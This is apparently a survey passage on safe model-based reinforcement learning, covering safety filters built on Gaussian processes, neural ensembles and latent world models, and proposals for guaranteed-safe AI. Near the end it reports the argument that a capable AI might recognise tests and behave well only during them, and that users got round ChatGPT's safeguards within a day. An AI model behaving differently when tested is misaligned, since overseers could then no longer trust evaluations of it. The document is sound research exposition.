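All $M$ samples miss with probability at most $(1-p)^M$. Setting this to $\delta$ gives

$$M \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln\!\big(1-e^{-d_x(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta))}\big)}.$$

For $\delta = 0.05$, two examples show how quickly the number grows.

| State variables | $B$ | $\phi(\zeta)$ | Chance that one sample is close | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 4.5 | 12 |
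| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 in 485 million | 1.45 billion |

Vignola and colleagues describe the formula as a conservative worst-case bound and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice.

Even the close sample differs slightly from the true dynamics, so the planner has to tighten the limit from $d$ to $d-\Delta_\zeta$, with

$$\Delta_\zeta = \zeta\sqrt{d_x}\,\frac{T^2 C_{\max}}{\sigma_w},$$

where $C_{\max}$ is the highest possible cost of one step. The length of the run appears twice, for the same reason as in the simulation lemma. More noise reduces the margin because it makes two slightly different predictions harder to tell apart. For a nearly noiseless machine, the margin becomes enormous.

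For example, a run might have 100 steps, four state variables measured in metres, noise of 0.1 metres and a cost of 1 for each unsafe step. If the limit is five unsafe steps per run and engineers can give up one of them as a margin, $\zeta$ can be at most 0.005 millimetres. Such a small $\zeta$ makes a close sample much rarer, which raises $M$. A larger $\zeta$ requires fewer samples but a wider margin, which must stay below the $\Delta$ in the third assumption.

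In each run $n$, SBSRL chooses its policy by solving

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_\pi\quad & J_r(\pi,\mu_n)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & J_c(\pi,f_n^m)\le d-\Delta_\zeta \quad\text{for } m=1,\dots,M,\\
& J_{s_n}(\pi,\mu_n)\ge d_\sigma^n .
\end{aligned}$$

The functions $f_n^m$ are the samples, clipped to the current error bounds. If the bounds are correct, clipping can only move a sample closer to the true dynamics, so the close sample stays close. The last line encourages exploration by requiring the total uncertainty $s_n$ expected along the policy's trajectory to be at least $d_\sigma^n$, so that the agent learns something from each run. If the policy with the highest reward already meets this threshold, the condition has no effect. Learning stops when no safe policy can meet it.

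The proof of safety is short. If the sample $f_n^m$ is the close one, the costs under $f_n^m$ and under the true dynamics $f$ differ by at most $\Delta_\zeta$, and therefore

$$J_c(\pi,f) \le J_c(\pi,f_n^m)+\Delta_\zeta \le d.$$

This can fail if the error bounds are wrong or if no sample is close, each with probability at most $\delta$. The theorem's guarantee therefore holds for all runs together with probability at least $1-2\delta$, or 90% for $\delta=0.05$.

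Another theorem shows that learning stops after finitely many runs, with a policy whose reward is within a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best reachable policy's reward. A policy is reachable if a continuous path of sufficiently safe policies connects it to the starting policies. If every path to a better policy leads through unsafe ones, the agent may never find it.

### What Vignola and colleagues ran

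The first tests of SBSRL used Gaussian processes on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a moving cart. With 30 samples, SBSRL stayed within the safety limit in every run and came close to the best reward. A version that applied the limit only to the average prediction broke it on both tasks.

These experiments depart from the theorem. By its formula, 30 samples are enough only if each has at least a 9.5% chance of being close to the true dynamics. The planner also discourages violations with a fixed penalty instead of enforcing the constraint exactly. The main experiments draw a new prediction at every step, while the proof assumes that one function is kept throughout. In a separate comparison, keeping one function earned similar rewards, also without violations.

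Doubling the number of observations multiplies a Gaussian process's computing time by about eight. For larger tasks, Vignola and colleagues therefore replace the Gaussian process with an ensemble of five neural networks. They also replace the known reward and cost functions with learned estimates. They state that this version is a heuristic and "does not inherit the GP theorems".

They tested the neural version on a remote-controlled race car that receives 60 commands per second. The car has seven state variables, but delays in its controls and sensors required including recent history, for a total of 45 inputs. Before learning began, they trained the model on 25,000 real transitions from a safe but suboptimal policy. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions with the tyres, and the limit allowed light contact. Over 75 runs, repeated with three random seeds, SBSRL improved on the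 initial policy and stayed within the limit. A version that used only the average of the ensemble's cost estimates had higher costs during learning.

In five simulated benchmark tasks, the neural version also met the limit throughout learning, over 25 training runs per task. MBPO, which has no safety mechanism, exceeded it in some of them. On the cart task, five networks were enough to stay safe, and adding more widened the margin but slightly reduced the reward.

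### ActSafe and the worst plausible model

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) relies on similar assumptions but keeps the worst case over all plausible models in its theorem. Its algorithm, ActSafe, maintains a set of policies classified as safe. It adds a policy if a nearby policy in the set has a worst-case cost far enough below the limit to cover the difference between the two policies. For a fixed number of runs, the agent ignores the task and follows the safe policy expected to yield the most new information. Afterwards it maximises reward.

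With probability at least $1-\delta$, every run is safe in expectation, and after enough exploration the agent finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can safely reach. The number of exploratory runs sufficient for this grows at least with the sixth power of run length, so doubling the length multiplies the number by at least 64.

The researchers acknowledge that ActSafe is difficult to implement for continuous states and actions. In their experiments with Gaussian processes, they approximate the worst case by the highest cost among several simulated trajectories. On a pendulum and a cart with a pole, ActSafe incurred no safety costs in ten exploratory runs, while a version without this pessimism incurred some. Pessimism also lowered the final reward. Vignola and colleagues compared ActSafe with SBSRL on the pendulum and found that SBSRL reached a good policy sooner, because it does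 not have to spend its first runs only exploring.

For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues use an ensemble of recurrent latent models and add a penalty for ensemble disagreement to the predicted cost, as in the bound derived from MOPO. The bound holds only for a suitable penalty weight, and they tune that weight as an ordinary hyperparameter. Recurrent latent models can also drift back to familiar states where the ensemble members agree, which would make the penalty too small.

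The theorem guarantees safety from the first run, but this version starts with 200,000 steps of data collection, during which violations do not count against the agent. On three simulated navigation tasks, the agent then violated the limit much less than the methods it was compared with and earned slightly less reward than the best of them. On harder versions of these tasks, where rewards are rare, it broke the limit once.

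### A neural ensemble inside a safety filter

SBSRL and ActSafe limit the expected cost of a run. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, aim for constraints that hold at every step, and their theory covers neural ensembles directly. Their filter, UPSi, builds on the predictive safety filter, which allows an action only if a safe plan can follow it. UPSi computes a tube meant to contain every state the robot could reach, rather than a single predicted path. The whole tube must avoid obstacles, end in a terminal safe set, and remain where the model is reliable.

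UPSi determines where that is using the same ratio as Infoprop, the aleatoric share of the total variance. For the sliding robot, this ratio was 0.71 on the dry floor and 0.11 on the unfamiliar wet floor.

UPSi averages the ratio over all state variables and accepts a state-action pair if the average is at least a threshold $\xi$. The accepted pairs form the *certain set*. The dry floor just passes at the threshold of 0.7 that Frauenknecht and colleagues chose for a cart with a pole, but fails at the 0.9 they chose for a drone.

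Averaging the ratio across variables can hide a low value in one of them. If three of four variables have a ratio of 0.99 and the fourth has 0.11, the average is 0.77, which passes the lower threshold. The ratio also measures model error relative to noise, not to the distance from an obstacle. On gravel, where the stopping distance has a standard deviation of 30 centimetres, a disagreement of 9 centimetres gives a ratio of 0.92, but on a precise machine with 1 centimetre of noise, a disagreement of 1 centimetre gives 0.5.

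### How the tube grows

With several state variables, the tube is a sequence of ellipsoids around the predicted path. With one variable, it is an interval whose half-width $r_n$ grows according to

$$r_{n+1} = |F|\,r_n + w + e_n.$$

$F$ is the factor by which one step multiplies a deviation from the path, $w$ is the largest possible effect of noise, and $e_n$ covers the error from approximating nonlinear dynamics with a linear model. If noise can move the robot by two centimetres per step and $e_n$ is negligible, the half-width after ten steps is 20 centimetres for $F=1$. A feedback controller that steers back towards the path and reduces $F$ to 0.8 would keep the half-width below 9 centimetres.

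Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the tube contains every reachable state. The theorem requires bounded noise, known limits on how sharply the dynamics and the noise change, and an ensemble that does not underestimate the noise inside the certain set. It also requires the model's average prediction there to have negligible bias. Showing that the filter can always find another safe plan takes further assumptions, including an initial controller that can keep the robot safe and a certain set that never shrinks.

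The assumption about bias plays much of the role that the bound $B$ plays for a Gaussian process. It is a strong assumption because the certain set depends on ensemble disagreement, which does not reveal errors that all members share. If the robot's sensors cannot distinguish a wet floor from a dry one, the ratio stays at 0.71. A tube of three standard deviations on either side of the predicted stopping distance then ends at 1.3 metres, but the robot slides 1.6 metres. The proof is still correct, but its assumption is false on the wet floor, and the filter cannot detect this.

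### UPSi in practice

Frauenknecht and colleagues checked the tube in one experiment. They trained an ensemble on plentiful data from a simulated cart-pole system and supplied the constants the theorem needs. They then simulated 100,000 trajectories from one starting state, and the tube contained the states the trajectories reached.

They then used a simpler filter to protect a learning agent on three simulated tasks. It differs from the theorem in several ways:

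- It adds up variances instead of worst cases. In the example above, the half-width after ten steps would be 6.3 centimetres instead of 20.
- It has no feedback controller to keep the tube narrow, and it checks certainty only along the predicted path, not throughout the tube.
- It may break constraints at a high penalty when it cannot satisfy them all, and it estimates the terminal safe set from past solutions.
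- If it finds no new plan, it follows the last valid one. Once that plan runs out, the agent's own action goes through unfiltered.

The researchers say that their simplifications "break the formal guarantees". They also chose the certainty threshold and the tube's size by trying different settings. On the pendulum, the tube extends only about 1.6 standard deviations in each direction.

The experiments compared UPSi with XMPSC, an earlier ensemble-based filter that does not check whether the model is certain. UPSi had fewer constraint violations, especially on the cart and the drone, and an agent using UPSi earned about as much reward as MBPO without a filter. The table shows how often each filter found no valid plan during training and how long UPSi took to compute an action.

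| | Pendulum | Cart with pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Steps without a valid plan, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| Steps without a valid plan, XMPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| Computing time per action, UPSi | 0.04–0.10 s | 0.27–1.7 s | 10–26 s |

These results support the certainty check, but the two filters also differ in other ways. The researchers also tuned UPSi for these tasks, while they used XMPSC's published settings. At ten seconds per command, UPSi is still far too slow for a real drone.

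### Does the proof count as evidence for the neural version?

The table sets each theorem against the most ambitious version that the researchers ran.

| | SBSRL | ActSafe | UPSi |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model:** theorem | Gaussian process | Gaussian process | Ensemble with negligible bias in the certain set |
| **Model:** implementation | Five neural networks | Ensemble of recurrent latent models | Five neural networks |
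| **Known constants:** theorem | Norm bound $B$, noise level | Norm bound $B$, noise level, limits on how sharply dynamics and cost change | Noise bound, limits on how sharply dynamics, noise and certainty change |
| **Known constants:** implementation | None; model trained on earlier data | None; tuned penalty weight | None; tuned threshold and tube size |
| **Safe start:** theorem | Policy that is safe under every model within the prior bound | Set of safe policies | Controller that keeps the robot in a safe set |
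| **Safe start:** implementation | 25,000 transitions from a safe policy | 200,000 steps without a safety penalty | 8,192 to 65,536 initial transitions |
| **Computation:** theorem | One constraint per sample, possibly billions | Worst case over all plausible models | Full tube at every step |
| **Computation:** implementation | One constraint per network | Cost plus weighted disagreement | Simplified tube |
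| **What was run** | Real race car, simulated benchmarks | Simulated navigation from images | Simulated pendulum, cart and drone |

The proofs are arguably informative about the neural versions. They show that the algorithm's logic is sound, so any failure must come from the model or a shortcut in the implementation. They also identify which part of the algorithm provides safety, and experiments with both kinds of model support this. Planning with the average prediction broke the limit with Gaussian processes and raised the cost on the real car, while requiring safety under every sampled model avoided both problems. Because the theorems have to cover the worst case, their requirements may be much stricter than a particular robot needs.

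As and colleagues also point out that their guarantee extends to any calibrated model and that methods exist for calibrating neural networks, so a neural network could in principle satisfy the theorem's assumption. However, calibration on test data usually ensures only that the error bounds hold for a certain share of predictions, whereas the theorem needs them to hold for every state and action at once. If the bounds hold for 95% of test cases, they fail for the other 5%, and a planner that favours overrated plans may well choose plans that rely on the wrong bounds.

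The objection to these proofs is that their safety guarantees depend on the model. The last step of the SBSRL proof needs one sample close to the true dynamics, which the theory provides by drawing many independent functions from a distribution broad enough to include one. Five networks trained on the same data are not independent draws from such a distribution. They can all be wrong in the same way, and if they are, a policy that is safe under all five can still be unsafe in reality, with no bound in the proof on how unsafe.

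The evidence for the neural versions is therefore experimental, and its strength depends on the number and variety of the tests. The race car completed 225 learning runs. Even if every run had stayed within the limit and carried the same risk, this would show with 95% confidence only that the risk was below 1.3% per run for that car on that course. The proofs are a good reason to build a neural system this way, but they cannot establish how often it will fail.

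Engineers can at least test the most important assumption, that the error bounds are calibrated. Frauenknecht and colleagues checked their tube against simulated trajectories, but only from a single starting state and with a fixed sequence of actions. A harder test would use the plans the planner selects, since those are most likely to depend on an error in the bounds.

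## Safety filters inside latent world models

Most safety limits so far have been simple functions of measured quantities, such as a car's distance from a tyre. Nobody can write such a function for spilling an open bag of sweets, because the bag hides the sweets and there is no practical equation for how they slide when a robot lifts it. But anyone can tell from a photograph whether they have spilled. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, build a safety filter from such images by applying Hamilton–Jacobi reachability in the latent space of a world model.

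### Reachability on imagined rollouts

The filter uses a world model's latent state $z$ and its prediction of the next one, $\hat z'$. People label recorded images as failures or non-failures, and a small network $\ell(z)$ learns to output a negative number for failures and a positive number otherwise. This classifier replaces the signed distance to an obstacle. The safety value function then solves

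$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(\hat z')\big]\Big\}.$$

When $\gamma = 1$, this is the Bellman equation for an exact model, except that learned predictions replace the true dynamics. A discount factor below 1 ensures that the equation has a unique solution.

A latent state can contain hundreds of numbers, far too many to compute $V$ on a grid. A reinforcement learning algorithm therefore uses imagined rollouts to approximate $V$ and to train a safety policy to keep it high. Each rollout starts from an encoded real image. In one experiment, Nakamura and colleagues stopped the rollouts after 25 steps to keep them from drifting too far from the data.

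When a person or a task policy proposes an action, the filter predicts the next latent state and evaluates $V$ there. If the value is above a small threshold, the action goes ahead; otherwise, the safety policy takes over. Among later versions, *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) uses the learned value function to correct actions smoothly instead of switching abruptly, and *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user provide an image at runtime to specify what the robot should avoid.

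For the filter to be safe, all four learned parts have to be right wherever the robot goes:

- The encoder must keep the information that determines safety, such as which end of the bag is open.
- The transition model must predict how each action changes the latent state.
- The classifier must recognise every failure.
- The value function must satisfy its equation, and the safety policy must achieve the value it promises.

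Even an exact solution of the equation can be too optimistic. If the best available action leads to a value of 1 with probability 0.9 and to a spill with value −1 with probability 0.1, the average is 0.8, well above the threshold of 0.3 that Nakamura and colleagues used on their robot. They mention using the worst of several sampled predictions as a more cautious alternative to the average. Here too, discounting can make the value positive when a failure is unavoidable but distant. If $\ell$ is 1 until an unavoidable failure $n$ steps ahead and −1 from then on, the value is $1 - 2\gamma^n$. This is positive for $\gamma = 0.99$ when the failure is 70 steps away, while for $\gamma = 0.9999$ it stays negative up to about 6,900 steps.

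### Tests with a car, blocks and sweets

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car that must steer around an obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly on a grid. The filter used images and the car's heading, and agreed with the exact solution on 97.6% of states. It wrongly accepted about 1.4% of the unsafe states. They then tested the learned safety policy from 250 starting states where the exact controller would always avoid the obstacle. The learned policy avoided it from 240 of them, and a policy trained with the true state and dynamics avoided it from 246.

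In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. A block fell in 36% of the 50 runs without the filter and in 20% of the 50 runs with it. In one recorded sequence, the value function indicated danger at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected the failure only at step 28, when they had fallen.

Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter on a real robot arm that had to pick up an open bag of Skittles. They trained its world model on 1,300 recordings, 150 of which showed spills during attempts to pick up the bag. They also deliberately trained one policy to grip the bag at the wrong end. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and in three of those four only a single sweet fell out. A well-trained policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without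 the filter, so the filter did not hinder it. The samples are small, and four failures in 15 runs are compatible with a true failure rate from 8% to 55%.

The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder captured the similarity between the bags but the transition model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves. They state that their implementation has no formal assurances, because errors in the world model, the classifier and the value function can combine.

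### When the model imagines an escape

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) shows how missing data can make a filter overconfident. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy trained a world model on images of a car but included no recordings of it entering one of the two forbidden regions. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove into that region, the predicted car suddenly jumped to a safe place elsewhere.

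The value function makes such errors worse because it assumes that the robot will take the best available action. Suppose the car has three actions, all of which lead to a crash with value −1. If the model wrongly predicts an escape with value 0.8 for one of them, the maximum is 0.8 and the filter classifies the car as safe. The safety policy then learns to choose that action, which is a form of model exploitation.

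Their filter, UNISafe, treats uncertain predictions as failures. An ensemble of five or ten networks learns to predict the next latent state from the current latent state and action. UNISafe measures their disagreement $u$ as the entropy of the combined prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, which separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. It then replaces the classifier's output with

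$$\tilde\ell(z,u) = \min\big\{\ell(z),\ \kappa\,(\epsilon-u)\big\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the uncertainty threshold and $\kappa$ a positive constant. The result is negative if the classifier sees a failure or if the uncertainty is above the threshold. Reachability analysis then finds the states from which the robot can avoid both.

The ensemble has to assess the whole step, because the imagined state after a jump looks ordinary on its own. In a test where the training data contained no failures, the filter accepted 44% of unsafe states when it used a detector that checked only the predicted latent state, and 5% when it used UNISafe's measure.

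Seo and colleagues also tested the filters on a simulated arm that has to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. The table gives the share of runs that ended in failure. One task policy learned by trial and error, the other by imitating safe runs. The harder version of the task varies the blocks' size, weight and friction.

| Task and policy | No filter | Filter without uncertainty | UNISafe |
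|---|---|---|---|
| Standard blocks, trial and error | 41% | 30% | 20% |
| Standard blocks, imitation | 44% | 51% | 15% |
| Harder blocks, trial and error | 52% | 49% | 22% |
| Harder blocks, imitation | 58% | 62% | 31% |

With the imitation policy, the filter without uncertainty was worse than no filter. UNISafe reduced failures in every row but left more runs unfinished. On the standard blocks with the imitation policy, for example, unfinished runs rose from 4% to 28%.

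Treating uncertainty as a failure also worked better than penalizing it in the reward. A policy trained with such a penalty failed in 63% of runs on the standard blocks, and adding UNISafe reduced this to 26%. Seo and colleagues also replayed 50 Jenga action sequences that had brought down the tower, using a real robot arm. The tower fell in 82% of replays when the filter did not account for uncertainty and in 8% with UNISafe.

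Better data can remove much of UNISafe's advantage. With 50 random car recordings added to 1,000 cautious ones, UNISafe classified states with 93% accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe states, compared with 84% for the filter without uncertainty. With 1,000 random recordings, both filters reached 97%.

The paper's appendix says that "safety cannot be guaranteed in all cases". The filter is learned by reinforcement learning in an imperfect model, and if the robot starts in an unfamiliar state or reaches one despite the filter, the safety policy may act unpredictably or make things worse. Seo and colleagues therefore add a rule that stops the robot and calls for human help when even the safety policy's action is too uncertain. This helps only if stopping is safe. UNISafe also relies on ensemble disagreement to measure uncertainty, and such disagreement stayed low when Cao and Bansal's car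 reached a slippery zone.

### When a safe and an unsafe state look the same

No measure of uncertainty can recover information that the encoder has discarded. Suppose that pushing a ball forwards is safe in one state and causes a collision in another, but the encoder gives both states the same $z$. A filter that decides from $z$ and the proposed action must make the same decision in both, so it either blocks the safe push or allows the collision. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) proves this for every such filter, however good its classifier or value function.

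One test of such a filter used a simulated maze where a planner steers a ball past a block. The test had 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The block was visible in the images, but the world model's encoder had learned to predict its own next latent state, which does not require encoding every visible object. The two latent states in each pair were almost identical. The filter treated both scenes the same way in every pair, blocking the action in 484 pairs and allowing it in the other 116.

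To measure this problem from recorded data, the researchers group similar latent states and actions into cells. If a cell contains 40 safe actions and one hazardous one, a filter that makes one decision per cell has to block all 41 to stop the hazard. The overlap is the share of all safe actions that fall in such mixed cells, which is also the smallest share that this kind of filter must block to stop every recorded hazard. It was 96–97% for the world model's latent state, 94–96% when the world model was also trained on safety labels, and 44–46% for a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. The overlap depends on cell size, and a classifier that can make different decisions within a cell may block fewer safe actions.

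A second encoder can recover information that the first one discarded, but it can't recover information the camera never recorded, such as how hot a pan is in an ordinary image. According to *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), the assumption that the latent state contains the safety-critical features is central to this approach.

A hidden quantity can also become dangerous while the latent model predicts perfectly. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) gives an example with two state variables. The encoder keeps only $x_1$, which stays at zero, while $x_2$ grows exponentially unless it starts at zero. Suppose the system is safe while $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$. It stays safe forever if $x_2$ starts at 0, but becomes unsafe after 4.6 seconds if $x_2$ starts at 0.01 and grows by a factor of $e$ every second. The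 latent states and actions are identical in both cases, so even an alarm that compares predictions with observations cannot distinguish them.

They also prove when a latent guarantee does carry over to the real system. It uses a control barrier function, a measure of safety that is positive in the safe region and that the controller never allows to fall fast enough to cross zero. Let $e$ be the largest error in the predicted motion of the latent state, $L$ the barrier's steepest slope and $k$ the rate at which the barrier may shrink. Let $D$ be the most by which true safety can fall below that of a reference state with the same latent state. If the barrier never overstates the safety of these reference states, the true safety $h$ satisfies

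$$h \ge -\Big(\frac{L\,e}{k} + D\Big).$$

For a robot with $L=1$, $e=0.02$ metres per second, $k=0.5$ per second and $D=0.1$ metres, the two terms add up to 0.14 metres. The engineer has to add this margin to the barrier and check that the controller can still enforce the new barrier. In the example with exponential growth, $D$ is infinite, so no margin is enough. Calculating $D$ also requires the true state, so the maze study uses the overlap instead.

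### What conformal prediction promises

Conformal prediction sets a filter's threshold from held-out examples and needs no assumptions about how the model works. Suppose a classifier gives every proposed action a danger score, and the filter blocks the action if the score reaches the threshold. Engineers collect nine hazardous actions that played no part in training. Their scores are

0.31, 0.42, 0.55, 0.60, 0.68, 0.74, 0.81, 0.90 and 0.97.

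The engineers are willing to miss 20% of hazards. They multiply 0.2 by $9+1$, get 2, and set the threshold at the second-lowest score, 0.42. If a tenth hazard comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. The filter lets it through only if it ranks lowest or second lowest, so the probability of a miss is 2 in 10. The maze study used 598 calibration hazards and a permitted miss rate of 2%, so the threshold was the 11th-lowest score.

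The argument requires the ten hazards to be exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to arrive in any order. It also holds for a poor classifier, but the filter will then usually block more safe actions. The 20% is an average over repeated draws of both the calibration hazards and the new one. It does not apply separately to each calibration set or each kind of hazard, as the maze results show.

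| Latent state used by the filter | All hazards allowed | Hazards caused by the block allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model's own | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| World model also trained on safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

All three filters miss about 2% of hazards overall, in line with their guarantees. But the first misses more than 15% of hazards caused by the block, which its latent state does not represent. With the third filter, which uses the separate encoder, the planner reached 72% of its goals, the same as with no filter. It reached 39% with the first filter and 32% with the second. However, 6% of runs with the third filter ended in contact with a wall, compared with 1% or fewer for the other two.

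A planner can break exchangeability by changing which states the robot visits. The calibration data in the maze came from random actions. If a planner kept steering the ball along routes where the block was the main danger, the first filter's miss rate could rise from 1.8% towards 15.3%, even though the engineers had calibrated it correctly. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian leave it to future work to extend the guarantee to a planner's actions. The filter can also break exchangeability, because every action it replaces changes the states that follow.

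UNISafe also uses conformal prediction, but to limit false alarms. Consecutive steps of one run are not exchangeable, so Seo and colleagues calibrate on whole runs. For Jenga, they used 30 runs and chose the threshold so that, with at least 90% probability, at least 90% of the steps in a new run of the same kind count as familiar. This guarantee does not cover how many unfamiliar steps the filter will catch.

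### Adjusting the error bound during operation

Adaptive conformal inference drops the assumption of exchangeability and corrects the error bound as the robot works. Let $\alpha$ be the target error rate. At each step, the method uses a working rate $\alpha_t$ to set the bound from past errors, then checks whether the new error exceeds it. If so, $\mathrm{err}_t = 1$, otherwise 0. The update is

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

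where $\lambda$ is a step size. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$ and widens the next bound, while each success narrows it slightly. When $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the bound becomes infinite and cannot be exceeded, so $\alpha_t$ rises again. Above 1, the reverse happens. Because $\alpha_t$ cannot drift far, adding up the updates over $T$ steps shows that

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha,1-\alpha\}+\lambda}{T\lambda}.$$

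This holds for any sequence of errors, including one produced by a planner that exploits the model.

Cao and Bansal apply this to the distance between the predicted latent state and the one inferred from the next image. Their filter searches for the lowest safety value within the error bound around each prediction and uses that value to decide whether to intervene. A cap on the bound, calibrated on whole runs, keeps the search from considering meaningless latent states. The bound starts at this cap, when the filter has little data, and can shrink if the predictions prove accurate, making the filter less conservative.

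They tested four filters in 480 runs on the real arm that tips a tomato into a bin, replaying successful and failed throws. When the camera images arrived late, their filter rescued about twice as many failed throws as the best alternative. In a simulation where an arm must not knock over a vase, UNISafe had fewer failures than their filter under such disturbances, but it often stalled and completed fewer runs.

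The theorem for this filter guarantees much less than the experiments showed. For a ten-second run at 15 steps per second with the settings used on the arm, it guarantees with at least 75% probability that the error exceeds the bound on at most 56% of steps. In a very long run, that limit falls to 45%.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, use the adaptive method with a model of physical states instead of images. They start from rough equations for a machine and learn a correction from a fixed set of sine and cosine functions. A control barrier function $h$, which is known, then restricts each action:

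$$h(\text{predicted next state}) \ge 0.3\,h(\text{current state}) + S.$$

The margin $S$ comes from recent errors in predicting this condition. If $h$ is now 0.5 and $S$ is 0.05, the predicted next value must be at least 0.20.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the whole learning process 100 times on each of two simulated machines. With the margin, a cart balancing a pole stayed in its safe region in all 100 repetitions, and a drone stayed safe in 98. Without the margin, the cart stayed safe in 19 and the drone in none. This is good evidence that accounting for model error helps. But Zhou and colleagues also claim in their theorem that the safety condition holds with at least 98% probability at every step, and their proof uses the coverage that ordinary conformal prediction gives for exchangeable data. They note that learning during operation can easily violate exchangeability. The adaptive method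 guarantees coverage only on average over many steps.

### Error rates and irreversible failures

A low long-run error rate does not rule out a fatal error at a particular moment. Suppose a robot plans a route of 1,000 steps, 980 on a flat floor and 20 beside a ledge. If its error bound holds on the flat floor but fails at every step beside the ledge, the error rate is 2%. The robot may fall at the first of those 20 steps, leaving no later steps to bring the average back down.

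*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) presents ACoFi, which offers what the paper describes as a soft guarantee. ACoFi compares each action's predicted safety value with an updated value after the next observation. When the predictions are too optimistic, it raises the threshold below which it intervenes. The guarantee is that, in the long run, at most a chosen share of the task policy's actions lead to a learned safety value below the required margin.

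They defend this kind of guarantee by arguing that a low safety value is not yet an accident, and the safety policy may still be able to recover. Early errors also make the filter more cautious, and if several tasks share the same source of error, errors on the first tasks calibrate the filter for the rest. A positive safety margin leaves some room for mistakes.

These replies are convincing when there is time between the first wrong prediction and the damage. The filter can get several observations of a tilting vase before it falls, but it gets no warning when a robot slips off a ledge. A robot must also survive its early tasks to learn from them. ACoFi also relies on the assumption that errors in its learned safety values tend to accompany real changes in safety. In Cao and Bansal's slippery zone, ACoFi's error signal stayed at zero for several steps after the car sped up, and the car crashed.

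Cao and Bansal argue for caution because a failure is irreversible, while an unfinished task leaves the robot intact and able to continue. This supports starting with the widest error bound, before the robot has made any mistakes. But the cap on that bound comes from earlier runs, so if the first serious error is larger than the cap, the filter may not account for the robot's actual state.

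## Proposals to certify advanced AI against a model of the world

The guarantees so far cover single machines with narrow jobs, such as a car in a yard or a robot arm at a table. Some researchers want similar guarantees for AI systems that could run a power grid or plan medical research. Their proposals keep the basic design of a safety filter and add ways to make the world model trustworthy.

### World model, specification and verifier

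*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) calls an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier establishes that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Ideally it provides a formal proof, but it may instead provide an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that approaches such a bound as computing power grows.

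For the robot beside the ledge, the world model is the table of slip probabilities, the specification is the limit of 0.05 on the probability of a fall, and the verifier is the calculation that uses the table to check whether a route meets that limit. The AI system that proposes the route can be an opaque neural network, because the verifier checks the route and not the network's reasoning.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot support such a guarantee. Testers can miss a rare failure, and a capable system might recognise a test and behave well only during it. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

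As in the simulation lemma, small model errors add up over a long plan. If the model is wrong with probability at most 0.001 at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for 1,000 steps is guaranteed only about a 37% chance of being safe in reality. Raising that guarantee to 99% requires an error probability of about 0.00001 per step, which anyone claiming the guarantee would have to justify.

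### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The levels differ in the evidence available that the model is right.

| Level | World model | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | Tests of the AI system itself |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Accuracy on test data |
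| 2 | Learned generator of causal models | Test data, and the weight it gives to models that people have written |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Experts' review of each assumed cause and effect |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physics | The proof, and the evidence for the physical laws |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | A proof that uses no facts about the environment |

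Dreamer, DINO-WM and the neural ensembles are all at level 1. Unlike them, a causal model specifies which quantities affect which others. At level 2, engineers could check whether the generator gives reasonable weight to the textbook formula for braking distance. At level 3, an expert reading the braking robot's model could notice that it has no variable for a wet floor. Ensemble disagreement could not reveal that omission, although an expert might also miss it.

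Level 4 requires a proof that everything that can happen under the laws of physics has a counterpart in the simpler model. Such proofs would take immense computation, and physical laws alone are not enough. For example, whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells that have to come from data. Level 5 suits properties that a program must satisfy for every input, such as never writing outside its own memory.

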